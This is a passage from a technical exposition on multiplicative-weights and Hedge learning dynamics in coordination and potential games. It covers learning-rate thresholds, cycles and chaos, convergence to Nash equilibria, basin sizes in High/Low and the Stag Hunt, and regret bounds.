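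Anagnostides and colleagues give a version for any number of players. They assume that the potential is L-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. When the players move simultaneously, the potential's rise then falls short of the sum of their separate gains by at most L/2 times the squared distance. Those gains add up to at least 1/η times the squared distance, so if η is at most 1/L, the potential rises by at least 1/(2η) times the squared distance.

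For two players, L is S/2 after we subtract a constant from the payoffs to centre them on zero, which doesn't change Hedge's updates. The condition η ≤ 1/L then becomes η ≤ 2/S, half the rate that the direct argument allows, but it guarantees a minimum increase. With n players, each player's action values depend on n − 1 others, so L can be as large as (n − 1)S/2 and the safe rate falls as n grows. Some games may allow a larger rate.

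### Two players and two bins

Palaiopanos and colleagues show what happens above the limit in a small game. Two players each put a ball into one of two bins. A player's payoff is −1/2 if alone in the bin and −1 if the other player chose it too. Both players always get the same payoff, so this is a coordination game in the strict sense, even though they do best by choosing different bins. The payoffs span a range of S = 1/2, so 4/S is 8.

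Let both players start with the same probability x of choosing the first bin, so that one number describes the state, as in the High/Low runs with equal starts. Hedge is simplest in terms of log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), and each round changes them by

new log-odds = old log-odds − η(x − 1/2).

The table follows two runs from x = 0.40, one on each side of the limit.

| Round | First bin, η = 7 | Cost per player | First bin, η = 10 | Cost per player |
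|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.400 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.753 | 0.300 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.540 | 0.752 | 0.760 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 0.470 | 0.751 | 0.190 | 0.846 |
| 7 | 0.513 | 0.750 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Both runs overshoot 1/2 in every round. At η = 7 the overshoot shrinks and the cost falls towards 0.75, the cost at the mixed equilibrium. At η = 10 the overshoot grows and the cost rises every round. In the first round at η = 10, each player's move alone would have lowered the cost by 0.024, for a combined gain of 0.049 before rounding, but the cross term added 0.060 to the cost.

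Near the mixed equilibrium, one round multiplies the distance from 1/2 by the slope of the map, 1 − η/4. The slope is −0.75 at η = 7 and −1.5 at η = 10. It reaches −1 exactly at η = 8, so the bound 4/S cannot be improved in this game.

Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that at η = 10 (ε = 1 − e^(−10) in their notation), almost every symmetric start leads to a cycle of period two. The exceptions are starts that reach exactly 1/2 after some number of rounds. The two points of the cycle solve log(x/(1 − x)) = 5x − 5/2, which gives 0.145 and 0.855. Each player's loss is about 0.876 in every round of the cycle, compared with 0.75 at the mixed equilibrium and 0.50 when the players use separate bins.

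Swapping the labels of player 2's bins and adding 1 to every payoff turns this into an ordinary matching game, in which the players get 1/2 if they choose the same label and 0 if they don't. The starting probabilities, 0.40 for both players, become 0.40 for player 1 and 0.60 for player 2. Each player then moves towards the other's probability but overshoots, so they trade sides. The couple who kept missing each other did the same when they switched to their best replies, except that Hedge players shift their probabilities instead of switching outright.

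The linear update, by contrast, converged to 1/2 when Palaiopanos and colleagues ran it in the bins game with the same ε. From 0.40 it gets within 0.0001 of 1/2 in a single round. However, the same ε gives the two updates different step sizes. When two actions have nearly equal values, the linear update multiplies their odds by about exp(ε × gap / (1 + εU)), so it acts like Hedge with the rate ε/(1 + εU). With U = −3/4 and ε just below 1, that rate is about 4, half of what Hedge can tolerate here.

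This also shows why the linear update is safe. With positive payoffs, its equivalent Hedge rate near a mixed equilibrium stays below 1/U however large ε becomes. Hedge has no such bound, so the players have to limit the rate themselves.

### From a cycle to chaos

The second example is the two-road game from the first section, in which the roads cost each driver 0.25 and 0.35 times the number of users. Its potential has |D| = 0.60, so the expected potential is sure to improve as long as η is below 8/0.60, about 13.3. Palaiopanos and colleagues set η to 40. With equal starts, and x now the probability of taking the first road, the update is

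new log-odds = old log-odds − 24(x − 3/4).

The mixed equilibrium is at 3/4, where the update has slope −3.5. Hedge players who start at about 0.4216 move to 0.9995, then to 0.83, and then back to where they began. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that such an orbit exists by applying the update three times. A start at 0.4 ends lower than it began and a start at 0.5 ends higher, so some start in between returns to itself.

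Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous map of an interval to itself has an orbit of period three, it has orbits of every period. It also has an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which produce runs that come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again, infinitely often. This is called Li–Yorke chaos. At the corresponding ε, the linear update in the same game moves from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.57 and 0.61, and on towards 0.75.

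Li–Yorke chaos guarantees only that some starting points lead to erratic behaviour. These may be so rare that a randomly chosen start is almost never one of them, and nearly all the others may converge to an ordinary cycle. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) studies when typical runs of the same family of maps share stable long-run frequencies. The answer depends on the parameters, since these maps exhibit every kind of behaviour that a one-dimensional system can have.

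Whether Hedge becomes chaotic at all depends on where the mixed equilibrium lies. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, study a large population whose members meet at random in pairs and do better if they choose different actions. One number again describes the state, and the Hedge map has the form above, with a(x − p) as the correction, where p is the mixed equilibrium and a is the learning rate times the strength of the incentives. They prove the following:

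- Hedge converges to p from every interior start if a is at most 2/(p(1 − p)).
- If p is exactly 1/2, a larger a gives a cycle of period two that attracts all but countably many starts, and no chaos however large a becomes.
- If p is anything else, Li–Yorke chaos appears once a is large enough.

The linear update converges to p in the same population at every rate. Both rules approximate the replicator dynamics, a differential equation in which an action's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. Its solutions also converge here. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos treat the contrast as a warning against using the differential equation to predict what finite steps will do.

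Their threshold is exact, and in the two-road game it corresponds to η = 17.8. The proof that the potential improves every round applies only up to η = 13.3, but players with equal starts still converge between 13.3 and 17.8. The route to chaos can also be long. With p = 0.45, the first cycle appears at a ≈ 8.1, its period doubles near a = 25, and an orbit of period three appears only near a = 55.5.

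Such values of a can arise from modest learning rates when the population is large. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) considers a continuum of drivers on two identical roads, where the delay is the p-th power of the traffic (p is now an exponent). An even split is stable if a is below 2^(p+1)/p, and above that a cycle of period two replaces it. Here a is proportional to the population size raised to the power p. If delays are proportional to traffic, doubling the traffic therefore halves the largest learning rate that keeps the even split stable. If delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, it divides that rate by sixteen. An increase in traffic can thus cause cycles even if drivers keep the same learning rate.

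Changing the details of the rule does not usually eliminate complex behaviour. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) reviews variants in which it persists even when players learn at different rates or adapt their rates over time. Discounting old payoffs, however, prevents chaos under some conditions.

### Every symmetric game with two actions

Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games…*, determine how common these failures of Hedge, also called exponential weights, are in symmetric games with two players and two actions each. In a symmetric game, the two players face the same payoffs with the roles exchanged, but they need not receive equal payoffs in every outcome.

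Two numbers determine the type of game. Let g_1 be the first action's advantage over the second when the other player uses the first, and g_2 its advantage when the other player uses the second. Wang and colleagues use the same constant rate η for both players and assume that both start with positive probability on each action and that neither starts exactly at the mixed equilibrium.

| Type of game | Start | Where Hedge converges | Limit on η |
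|---|---|---|---|
| g_1 and g_2 have the same sign: one action is always better | Any | The one pure equilibrium, exponentially fast | None |
| g_1 > 0 > g_2: players want to match | Same side of the mixed equilibrium | A pure equilibrium, exponentially fast | None |
| g_1 > 0 > g_2 | Opposite sides | A pure equilibrium or the mixed one | 8/(\|g_1\| + \|g_2\|) |
| g_1 < 0 < g_2: players want to differ | Unequal | A pure equilibrium | None |
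| g_1 < 0 < g_2 | Identical | The mixed equilibrium | 8/(\|g_1\| + \|g_2\|) |

If one of g_1 and g_2 is zero, Hedge converges to an equilibrium at any learning rate η, though one player may end up mixing while the other plays a single action. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, g_1 and g_2 are at most 2 in absolute value, so any η below 2 is enough for convergence.

The theory of potential games makes these results less surprising than Wang and colleagues suggest. They point to how often researchers have found Hedge to oscillate. Every symmetric game with two actions is a potential game, with a potential Φ that equals g_1 when both players choose the first action, −g_2 when both choose the second and 0 when they differ. Hedge takes the same steps as in the coordination game with payoff Φ, for which D is g_1 − g_2. If g_1 and g_2 have opposite signs, |D| is |g_1| + |g_2|, and the ascent condition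 η < 8/|D| is the bound in the table.

Wang and colleagues leave open what happens if the players learn at different rates. The same argument partly answers this question by showing that the potential still rises in every round if the geometric mean of the two rates is below the bound.

Their classification goes further than the ascent argument in the cases where it puts no limit on η. In the two-bin game, players who start at different points end up in separate bins for any η. At η = 10, players who both start at 0.40 end up in the cycle, but if they start at 0.40 and 0.41, each puts more than 99% probability on a different bin after five rounds. On the cycle, the difference between their log-odds more than doubles every round, so even a difference of one millionth becomes large after about 17 rounds.

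The chaotic example is just as fragile. At η = 40, drivers in the two-road game who start with different probabilities end up on different roads. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved their theorems for symmetric starts, which form a line within the square of all possible starts.

In any two-player, two-action coordination game, we can label the actions so that the players want to match. Raising one player's probability of the first action then makes that action more attractive to the other. So if both players start one run slightly more inclined to the first action than in another run, they remain more inclined to it, and the difference in log-odds between the runs grows every round. Hence, for every η, a run that starts near a cycle with both players nudged toward the same action cannot settle back onto it.

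Cycles exist when the step size is above the bound. Wang and colleagues construct them in matching games too, where the two players start at mirror-image probabilities and swap them forever. But if the starting probabilities were even slightly off from mirror images, the players would not stay on the cycle.

Large populations lack this protection. When a single probability describes all the drivers, no second player can break the tie, and play approaches the cycle of period two from nearly every starting point. It is also unclear how far the convergence seen with two players extends to games with more than two actions. In preliminary simulations by Wang and colleagues, Hedge often converged in symmetric games of this kind, but not always.

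Optimistic Hedge, a popular remedy for oscillation, makes matters worse in coordination games. At each update it uses twice the latest payoff minus the one before as a guess at the next payoff, which reduces oscillation in zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) compares the two rules by tracking the volume of a small region of starting points in the space of accumulated payoffs. Ordinary Hedge expands the region in zero-sum games and shrinks it in coordination games. Optimistic Hedge does the reverse, and the expansion in coordination games makes it sensitive to tiny differences in the starting point.

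With two actions, ordinary Hedge behaves differently in coordination and zero-sum games because the k_1k_2 term below changes sign. In log-odds coordinates, one round multiplies a small area by 1 − k_1k_2 in a coordination game and by 1 + k_1k_2 in a zero-sum game, where k_i = η|D|x_i(1 − x_i). For small steps, the coordination-game factor is between 0 and 1, so the area shrinks. In the two-bin game at η = 10, the factor is −5.25 at the mixed equilibrium, so a small area there grows more than fivefold and its orientation flips.

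### Taking turns

All of these failures come from the cross term, which is zero when only one player moves. If the players alternate, each updating against the other's latest strategy, every update therefore raises U by the symmetrised KL divergence divided by η. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that under alternating updates no FTRL rule can lower the potential, whatever the learning rate.

Suppose the players take turns updating in the two-bin game at η = 10, again starting with both at 0.40. Player 1 moves first, to 0.644, as before. Player 2 now responds to 0.644 instead of 0.40 and moves to 0.136, then player 1 moves to 0.986 and player 2 to 0.001. The cost per player falls from 0.760 to 0.736, 0.697, 0.573 and 0.508. After two turns each, the players are almost certain to choose different bins. With simultaneous updates from the same start and rate, their cost climbed towards 0.876.

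Players who take turns also do not need to know the payoff range S or how many others are moving. When players update simultaneously, they need S to check that their learning rates are below 4/S, and with more than two players the safe rate also depends on how many move at once.

Alternating players instead need an agreed order, which is itself a form of coordination, and fresh action values after every move. With n players, each updates only once every n turns. Simultaneous updating needs no schedule, and in a large crowd it may be the only realistic assumption. Alternation also leaves the problem of slow convergence largely unsolved, since the exponentially slow runs that Anagnostides and colleagues construct for simultaneous players also occur with alternating ones.

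## Where the dynamics settle, and at which equilibrium

If the common value U rises every round, it must level off, but the strategies might still keep moving among profiles of equal value. Three arguments show that the players settle at a Nash equilibrium, though two of them need an extra assumption. All three apply to the linear update at any admissible rate, and to Hedge when its rate is low enough for U to rise every round.

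### From a rising payoff to a Nash equilibrium

A profile y is a limit point of a run if the run comes arbitrarily close to y infinitely often. Every run has at least one, because the set of mixed profiles is closed and bounded. Let f(y) be the profile that one update produces from y. The update is continuous, so f(y) is also a limit point. U converges along the run, so U(y) = U(f(y)). An update raises U everywhere except at a fixed point, so y is a fixed point. Palaiopanos and colleagues use essentially the same argument to prove that limit points are fixed points in congestion games.

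A run could still have several limit points and move back and forth between them. Suppose the fixed points are isolated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood containing no other. Then there are finitely many, and we can draw a small ball around each, with a gap between any two balls. The run eventually stays inside the balls, since all its limit points are there. Its steps shrink to zero, because the ascent inequalities bound the sum of their squares. Once the steps are shorter than the narrowest gap, the run cannot get from one ball to another. It therefore stays in one ball and converges to the fixed point there.

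Anagnostides and colleagues note that Nash equilibria are isolated in almost all potential games. The same is true of fixed points, because each fixed point is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that keeps only the actions played with positive probability, and a finite game contains finitely many smaller games.

The last argument shows that the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that a run starts with positive probability on every action and converges to x\*, and that x\* is not a Nash equilibrium. Since x\* is a fixed point, every action that player i uses there is worth exactly U(x\*). If player i can gain by deviating, it must be through an unused action a, with x\*_i(a) = 0 and q_i(a) > U at x\*. Both q_i(a) and U vary continuously with the profile, so there are a number ζ > 0 and a round t_0 after which q_i(a) exceeds U by at least ζ. From then on, every update multiplies the probability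 of a by

(1 + εq_i(a)) / (1 + εU) > 1.

That probability was positive at round t_0, because the update never turns a positive probability into zero. It then grows in every later round, so it cannot tend to zero, which contradicts x\*_i(a) = 0. So x\* must be a Nash equilibrium. Under Hedge the factor tends to exp(η(q_i(a) − U(x\*))), which is also greater than 1, and the rest of the proof is the same.

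The High/Low game illustrates the argument. Suppose the players start very close to the mismatch in which player 1 plays High and player 2 plays Low. Player 1 plays High with probability 0.999, player 2 plays it with probability 0.001, and both use the linear update with ε = 1. Player 2's probability of High nearly doubles in each of the first few rounds and passes 1/3 in the tenth. Player 1's probability of Low also grows at first but never exceeds about 2.2%, and play converges to High-High.

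This last proof does not depend on the players sharing a payoff. In any game, if a run of either rule starts with positive probability on every action and converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. The shared payoff ensures that runs converge, which they fail to do in Matching Pennies.

### When the equilibria form a continuum

Mehta and colleagues give a small coordination game in which the equilibria are not isolated. One player chooses a row, the other a column, and both receive the entry:

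| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 4 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom | 2 | 3 |

If the column player mixes evenly, each of the three rows is worth 2.5. The row player can then mix them in many ways that leave the column player indifferent, from half Top and half Middle to a quarter Middle and three quarters Bottom. All the mixtures on the line between these two are equilibria worth 2.5. The gap argument fails on such a line, because a run could drift along it forever in ever smaller steps, with U hardly changing.

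Losert and Akin ruled out this kind of drift in 1983 for a related system in population genetics. They studied a single population, with shares z_i and a symmetric table A of positive numbers, in which each share grows in proportion to its value:

z_i′ = z_i · (Az)_i / (z · Az).

They proved that every run converges to a single fixed point, even if the fixed points form a continuum. (Mehta and colleagues quote the theorem without requiring symmetry, but it needs it. With a positive table based on rock-paper-scissors, the same rule spirals outward.)

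Mehta and colleagues turn two players into one population. They halve both mixed strategies and join them into one list z, whose entries add up to one. If B is the table of weights 1 + εu, the table for the combined population is

A = [ c, B − c ; Bᵀ − c, c ],

where c stands for a block filled with a constant smaller than every entry of B. Each player's half always sums to 1/2, so the constant cancels. What remains is the linear update for each player separately. Every run of the linear update in a two-player coordination game therefore converges, whatever the equilibria look like, provided that both players use the same rate and all the weights are positive.

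For more players, *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) proves that every trajectory of the continuous-time replicator dynamics converges to a single fixed point in two classes of games. These are congestion games whose costs grow linearly with the number of users, and networks in which each player plays a two-player coordination game with every neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs. In both classes, players affect one another only in pairs.

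Their proof measures distance from a limit point q by the KL divergence of q from the current profile, plus twice the total probability on actions that do strictly worse at q. Near q, this measure decreases as long as the potential is below its value at q. Once the run is close enough to q, it cannot leave the neighbourhood, so q is its only limit point. Neither this theorem nor the two-player one covers the discrete update in a general game with three or more players.

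### Why play rarely ends at a mixed equilibrium

Almost no starting point leads to a mixed equilibrium, because of the curvature of U. This matters because mixed equilibria can have low payoffs, such as only 1/3 in High/Low. Random two-player coordination games also tend to have exponentially many mixed equilibria, far more than pure ones.

At an equilibrium where every player uses every action, all of a player's actions have the same value, so a small change in the profile has no first-order effect on U. The second-order effect depends on the matrix of second derivatives of U. Since U is linear in each player's own probabilities, the second derivatives with respect to two probabilities of the same player are zero. The matrix therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and its trace is zero. The trace is still zero if we allow only changes that keep each player's probabilities summing to one, because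 each such change is a combination of moves by single players.

The trace of a symmetric matrix is also the sum of its eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues sum to zero but are not all zero, some are positive and some are negative, so the equilibrium is a saddle where U rises in some directions and falls in others. If the players leave some actions unused, the same reasoning applies to the actions they do use.

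At the mixed equilibrium of High/Low, the eigenvalues are 3/2 for moves in the same direction and −3/2 for moves in opposite directions. Near this equilibrium, one round of the linear update with ε = 1 turns small deviations d_1 and d_2 into about d_1 + d_2/4 and d_2 + d_1/4. Their sum therefore grows by about a quarter each round, and their difference shrinks by about a quarter. A run can converge to the mixed equilibrium only if the growing part is exactly zero, which happens only for starting points on a single curve of zero area.

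The centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems makes this precise for any number of players. Near a fixed point with at least one direction of growth, all the starting points that stay nearby forever lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume. Starting points farther away may reach that surface later. To rule out a positive volume of them, the update must not collapse a region of positive volume onto a surface. In High/Low, the parameter-free update does collapse the square of starting points onto its diagonal, because it moves both players to the same probability after one round. The almost-everywhere theorems therefore need either noise or a condition that keeps the update invertible.

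Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos began this line of work in 2009. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (Chen and Lu, 2016) summarises their result: when all players in a congestion game use the multiplicative update, they reach a pure Nash equilibrium with high probability in most games. The players' actual strategies converge, not just their averages over time. Each player must know what every action would have cost against the others' current strategies. The update is exponential with a small learning rate, and Mehta and colleagues note that the discrete version includes added noise, which simplifies the stability analysis.

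Kleinberg and colleagues also identified which mixed equilibria are hard to exclude. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one randomising player switches to playing one of its used actions for certain, every other randomising player stays indifferent among its own used actions. Pure equilibria satisfy this trivially. In coordination games, weak stability holds exactly when the second derivatives vanish in every allowed direction, which is the case the trace argument leaves out.

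Mehta and colleagues proved that, with two players and no noise, the linear update converges to a weakly stable equilibrium from all starting points except a set of zero volume, if all the weights 1 + εu are positive. A mixed equilibrium between two players is weakly stable only if every combination they might play has the same payoff. That cannot happen if no row or column of the table contains the same number twice, so in such games almost every start leads to a pure equilibrium. The game with Top, Middle and Bottom meets this condition. It has a line of mixed equilibria with payoff 2.5, but almost every start leads to one of the two cells with payoff 4.

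Panageas and colleagues extended the result to any number of players, and to any twice continuously differentiable function in place of U. For small enough rates, the set of starting points that converge to a fixed point where the function curves upward in some direction, or where an unused action would do better, has zero volume. They also conclude that almost every starting point converges to one of the remaining fixed points, assuming that the function is a ratio of polynomials and that its stationary points are isolated. They prove that a small enough rate exists for each function but do not give its size. For two-player coordination games, Mehta and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it does not require small rates or isolated points.

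With three players, the second derivatives can vanish even though U is not at a maximum. Suppose each player chooses +1 or −1 and all three receive the product. If m_i is the average of player i's choice, then U = m_1m_2m_3. All the second derivatives vanish when everyone mixes evenly (m_i = 0), yet U rises if all three lean towards +1. Under the linear update, three players who start with the same probability of +1, below 1/2, converge very slowly to even mixing, where their payoff is 0 although 1 is available. In continuous time, the three quantities 1 − m_i² keep constant ratios, so players can end at even mixing only if their starting probabilities are equally far from 1/2. These starts again have zero volume. Weak stability therefore does not guarantee that an equilibrium attracts a positive volume of starts.

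### Which pure equilibrium the players reach

High/Low has two pure equilibria, and both attract a sizeable set of starts. In continuous time we can find the boundary between these sets exactly. Write x and y for the two players' probabilities of High. The advantage of High over Low for player 1 is y − (1 − y)/2 = (3y − 1)/2, so the replicator dynamics are

dx/dt = ½ · x(1 − x)(3y − 1), dy/dt = ½ · y(1 − y)(3x − 1).

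Multiply the equation for x by (3x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) and the equation for y by (3y − 1)/(y(1 − y)). Both right sides become ½(3x − 1)(3y − 1), so the left sides are equal:

(3x − 1)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dt = (3y − 1)/(y(1 − y)) · dy/dt.

The left side is the rate of change of −log(x(1 − x)²), and the right side is the same expression in y. The ratio of x(1 − x)² to y(1 − y)² therefore stays constant along every run.

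At the mixed equilibrium x = y = 1/3, so the ratio is 1. Any run that converges there must have had a ratio of 1 from the start, which means x(1 − x)² = y(1 − y)². Moving everything to one side and factoring gives

(x − y) · (x² + xy + y² − 2(x + y) + 1) = 0.

The first factor is zero on the diagonal, where the players move together, away from 1/3. The second gives the boundary:

x² + xy + y² − 2(x + y) + 1 = 0.

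In the square of possible starts, this is a curve from one mismatch, (0, 1), through (1/3, 1/3) to the other, (1, 0). Starts below the curve lead to Low-Low and starts above it to High-High. If player 1 starts at 0.10, player 2 has to start above about 0.646 for the pair to reach High-High. If they start at 0.10 and 0.60, they end at Low-Low, even though their average probability of High is 0.35, above 1/3.

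When the players start on opposite sides of 1/3, the function g(x) = x(1 − x)² also determines which one pulls the other across. It peaks at 1/3 and decreases on either side, and the player with the smaller value of g prevails. In the example, g(0.10) = 0.081 and g(0.60) = 0.096, so the player who leans towards Low pulls the other below 1/3.

Solving the boundary for y gives y = (2 − x − √(4x − 3x²))/2. The area under this curve from x = 0 to x = 1 is (18 − 2√3π)/27, or about 0.264. So if the players' starting probabilities are uniformly random, about 26% of starts end at Low-Low and 74% at High-High. High-High pays 1 and Low-Low pays ½, so the average final payoff is 0.736 × 1 + 0.264 × ½, or about 0.87 out of a possible 1.

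Panageas and Piliouras calculated these areas for the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. Each gets 5 if both choose Stag and 2 if both choose Hare. If they differ, the one who chose Hare gets 4 and the other gets 0. Subtracting 4 from a hunter's payoffs whenever the other chooses Stag doesn't change that hunter's preferences, and it leaves a coordination game worth 1 at Stag-Stag and 2 at Hare-Hare. This is High/Low with the payoffs doubled, so the runs follow the same paths as in High/Low and 74% of starts lead to Hare-Hare. In the Stag Hunt this is the worse outcome, and the average payoff is about 2.8 out of a possible 5. The dynamics favour the equilibrium with the higher potential, which need not have the higher payoff unless both players always receive the same payoff.

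Game theorists call an equilibrium of such a game risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who plays each action with equal probability. Hare-Hare is risk-dominant in the Stag Hunt, as High-High is in High/Low. Earlier work had shown that the risk-dominant equilibrium attracts at least half of the starting points, and Panageas and Piliouras found the exact share.

### How much the starting point costs

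The boundary also depends on the learning rate. Suppose the players start with probabilities 0.10 and 0.67 of playing High. In continuous time this is just on the High side, and with the linear update at ε = 1 they also go to High-High. At ε = 100, one round takes them to 0.302 and 0.327. Both are now below 1/3, so they end at Low-Low. U rises at every step in both runs, but at the larger rate player 2 falls below 1/3 before player 1 rises above it.

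Mehta and colleagues worked out the boundary for the parameter-free update, the limit of very large rates. They used a game that pays w when both players choose the better action, 1 when both choose the worse and 0 when they differ. After one round the two players have the same strategy, so that round decides the result. In High/Low, which corresponds to w = 2, the players reach High-High exactly when 4xy > (1 − x)(1 − y). Their formula for the area gives these results for uniformly random starts:

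| Better payoff ÷ worse payoff | Starts that end at the worse equilibrium | Average final payoff, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.97 |

As the better equilibrium becomes more valuable, players lose more when they settle at the other one, but they settle there less often. The average loss is greatest when w is about 2, so High/Low is close to the worst case in this family. Panageas and Piliouras define the average price of anarchy as the best payoff divided by the average final payoff. They show that, in continuous time, its largest value over this family lies between 1.15 and 1.21. The ordinary price of anarchy, which uses the worst equilibrium instead of the average, grows without limit as w does.

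They find small average losses in other games too. If a central player plays this game with any number of neighbours at once, the average price of anarchy is at most 1.42. If N players each put a ball into one of N bins and the cost is the load of the fullest bin, the average price of anarchy is exactly 1, because almost every start leads to one ball per bin, although some equilibria have much fuller bins.

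These averages are based on uniformly random starting strategies. Players who are all used to playing Low start near Low-Low, so the 74% does not apply to them. The average also does not show how stable a poor equilibrium is once players are near it, since none of them has a reason to try High.

For games with more than two actions, little is known about the exact basins of attraction, the sets of starts that lead to each equilibrium. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, recounts that Zhang and Hofbauer expressed the basin areas in two-action games as integrals. They doubted that a simple formula could even predict which equilibrium the dynamics reach from the evenly mixed start in a symmetric coordination game with three actions.

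Hirota instead gives a test that can confirm that a given start leads to a given strict equilibrium. For each player, the test tracks the log-odds of the target action against its strongest rival action. The payoffs and the partner's log-odds are enough to give a lower bound on how fast a player's log-odds grow. Integrating the two players' bounds over log-odds gives a quantity E, and if E is positive at the start, both players converge to the target. In High/Low, E reduces to a comparison of g(x) with g(y), and the test recovers the whole basin.

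In this test, as in High/Low, one player's high initial probability on an action can make up for the other's low one. Hirota's example has an action called coordination, which pays both players 2 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. The other three actions form a rock-paper-scissors game. The row player starts with 10% probability on coordination and the column player with 96%. Coordination is initially the column player's worst action, so the column player's probability of choosing it falls at first. The test nevertheless proves that both players end up choosing coordination. In Hirota's experiments with random games, however, the share of starting points for which the test could determine the outcome shrank rapidly as the number of actions grew.

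### A rule that does find the best outcome

At Low-Low, neither player has a reason to leave under multiplicative weights. To get out, one of them has to abandon an action without first checking that the alternative is better. A simple rule for common-payoff games uses this idea and reaches the best outcome almost all of the time in the long run.

Each player plays a single action per round, chosen at random in the first. In each later round, a shared random number picks one player, and the others repeat their last action. The chosen player uses only the last payoff, u. With probability exp(−α(u − u_min)), that player draws an action uniformly from the whole list, including the last one played. Otherwise, the player repeats the last action. Here u_min is a lower bound on the payoffs, and α > 0 sets how strongly a good payoff discourages switching.

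Suppose the combinations a and a′ differ only in one player's action. If there are n players with k actions each, the chance of moving from a to a′ in one round is exp(−α(u(a) − u_min))/(nk). Multiplied by exp(αu(a)), this becomes exp(αu_min)/(nk), which doesn't depend on a. The same calculation for the move from a′ to a gives the same number. If the players are at each combination with probability

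p(a) = exp(αu(a)) / Σ_b exp(αu(b)),

moves from a to a′ are therefore exactly as frequent as moves back, and the distribution stays the same from round to round. It is called the softmax distribution. The players can get from any combination to any other, and there is always some chance of staying put, so their long-run behaviour approaches this distribution from every start. As α grows, it concentrates on the combinations with the highest payoff.

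In High/Low with u_min = 0, a player at Low-Low redraws with probability exp(−α/2). Half of those redraws lead to a mismatch, and from there the next change is equally likely to lead to High-High or back to Low-Low. This gives the following trade-off:

| α | Long-run share of rounds at High-High | Average rounds to get from Low-Low to High-High |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 53 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 598 |
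| 20 | 99.995% | about 88,000 |

A larger α makes the final outcome better but lengthens the wait. In larger games the wait can be hopeless. To guarantee an average payoff within δ of the best payoff u\*, it is enough to set

α = (n log k + log((u\* − u_min)/δ)) / (u\* − u₂),

where u₂ is the second-highest payoff in the table. If u₂ lies halfway between u_min and u\*, a player at a second-best combination then redraws less than once in kⁿ turns. The table has kⁿ entries, so twenty players with two actions each would wait more than a million rounds for a single redraw. They could have tried every combination in that time.

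Players using this rule don't need to know the value of any action they did not play, but they do need the shared random number, which ensures that only one of them moves at a time. Their actions are also correlated through the last round, whereas under multiplicative weights each player draws independently from its own strategy. Players using the rule never settle completely, because one of them occasionally leaves High-High.

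In the natural extension to games with different payoffs, whether the chosen player redraws depends on that player's own last payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who cooperates alone gets the lowest payoff, so they always redraw when chosen and switch to defection half the time. The lone defector gets the highest payoff and almost never redraws. So lone defection usually turns into mutual defection, and very rarely into mutual cooperation.

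If player i's move takes the players from a to a′, the ratio of the long-run probability of a′ to that of a is exactly exp(α(u_i(a′) − u_i(a))). In a potential game, this payoff difference equals the change in the potential Φ, so the long-run distribution is the softmax of αΦ. In the prisoner's dilemma, Φ is highest at mutual defection. At α = 5, both players defect in about 98.7% of rounds and both cooperate in about one round in three million. In the Stag Hunt, the same rule leads them to Hare-Hare, where each gets 2 instead of the 5 they would get at Stag-Stag.

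## What regret proves and what it does not

The convergence proofs so far rely on the rising common value U and do not use regret. Each player's average regret also vanishes, which has a short proof, but this implies something weaker than Nash equilibrium and does not imply that the strategies settle.

### The bound and its proof

A player with m actions starts by giving each action a weight of 1. After round t, the player multiplies the weight of action a by 1 + εq^t(a), where q^t(a) is the action's value in that round. The player chooses action a in round t with probability x^t(a), proportional to its weight. This is the linear update started from an even mixture. The total weight before round t is V^t, and the player's payoff is r^t = Σ_a x^t(a)q^t(a), which equals U(x^t) in a coordination game. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and ε is at most 1/2.

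One round multiplies the total weight by exactly 1 + εr^t. Since 1 + z ≤ exp(z), the payoffs received limit the total from above:

V^{T+1} ≤ m · exp(ε Σ_t r^t).

The total is also at least as large as the weight of any single action a. Because log(1 + z) ≥ z − z² when |z| ≤ 1/2,

V^{T+1} ≥ Π_t (1 + εq^t(a)) ≥ exp(ε Σ_t q^t(a) − ε² Σ_t q^t(a)²).

If the player earned little, the total weight is small, and then no action can have a large weight. Taking logarithms and dividing by ε gives

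Σ_t q^t(a) − Σ_t r^t ≤ (log m)/ε + ε Σ_t q^t(a)².

This holds for every action a, including the best one in hindsight, so it bounds the regret. *The Multiplicative Weights Update method* proves a slightly weaker version for an exponential rule, with |q^t(a)| in place of the square, and notes that the linear rule satisfies the same bound.

For Hedge, the total weight grows each round by the factor Σ_a x^t(a) exp(ηq^t(a)). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that this factor is at most exp(ηr^t + η²S²/8), where S is the length of the range of payoffs. The weight of action a is exactly exp(η Σ_t q^t(a)), so the lower bound needs no approximation, and the regret is at most

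(log m)/η + ηS²T/8.

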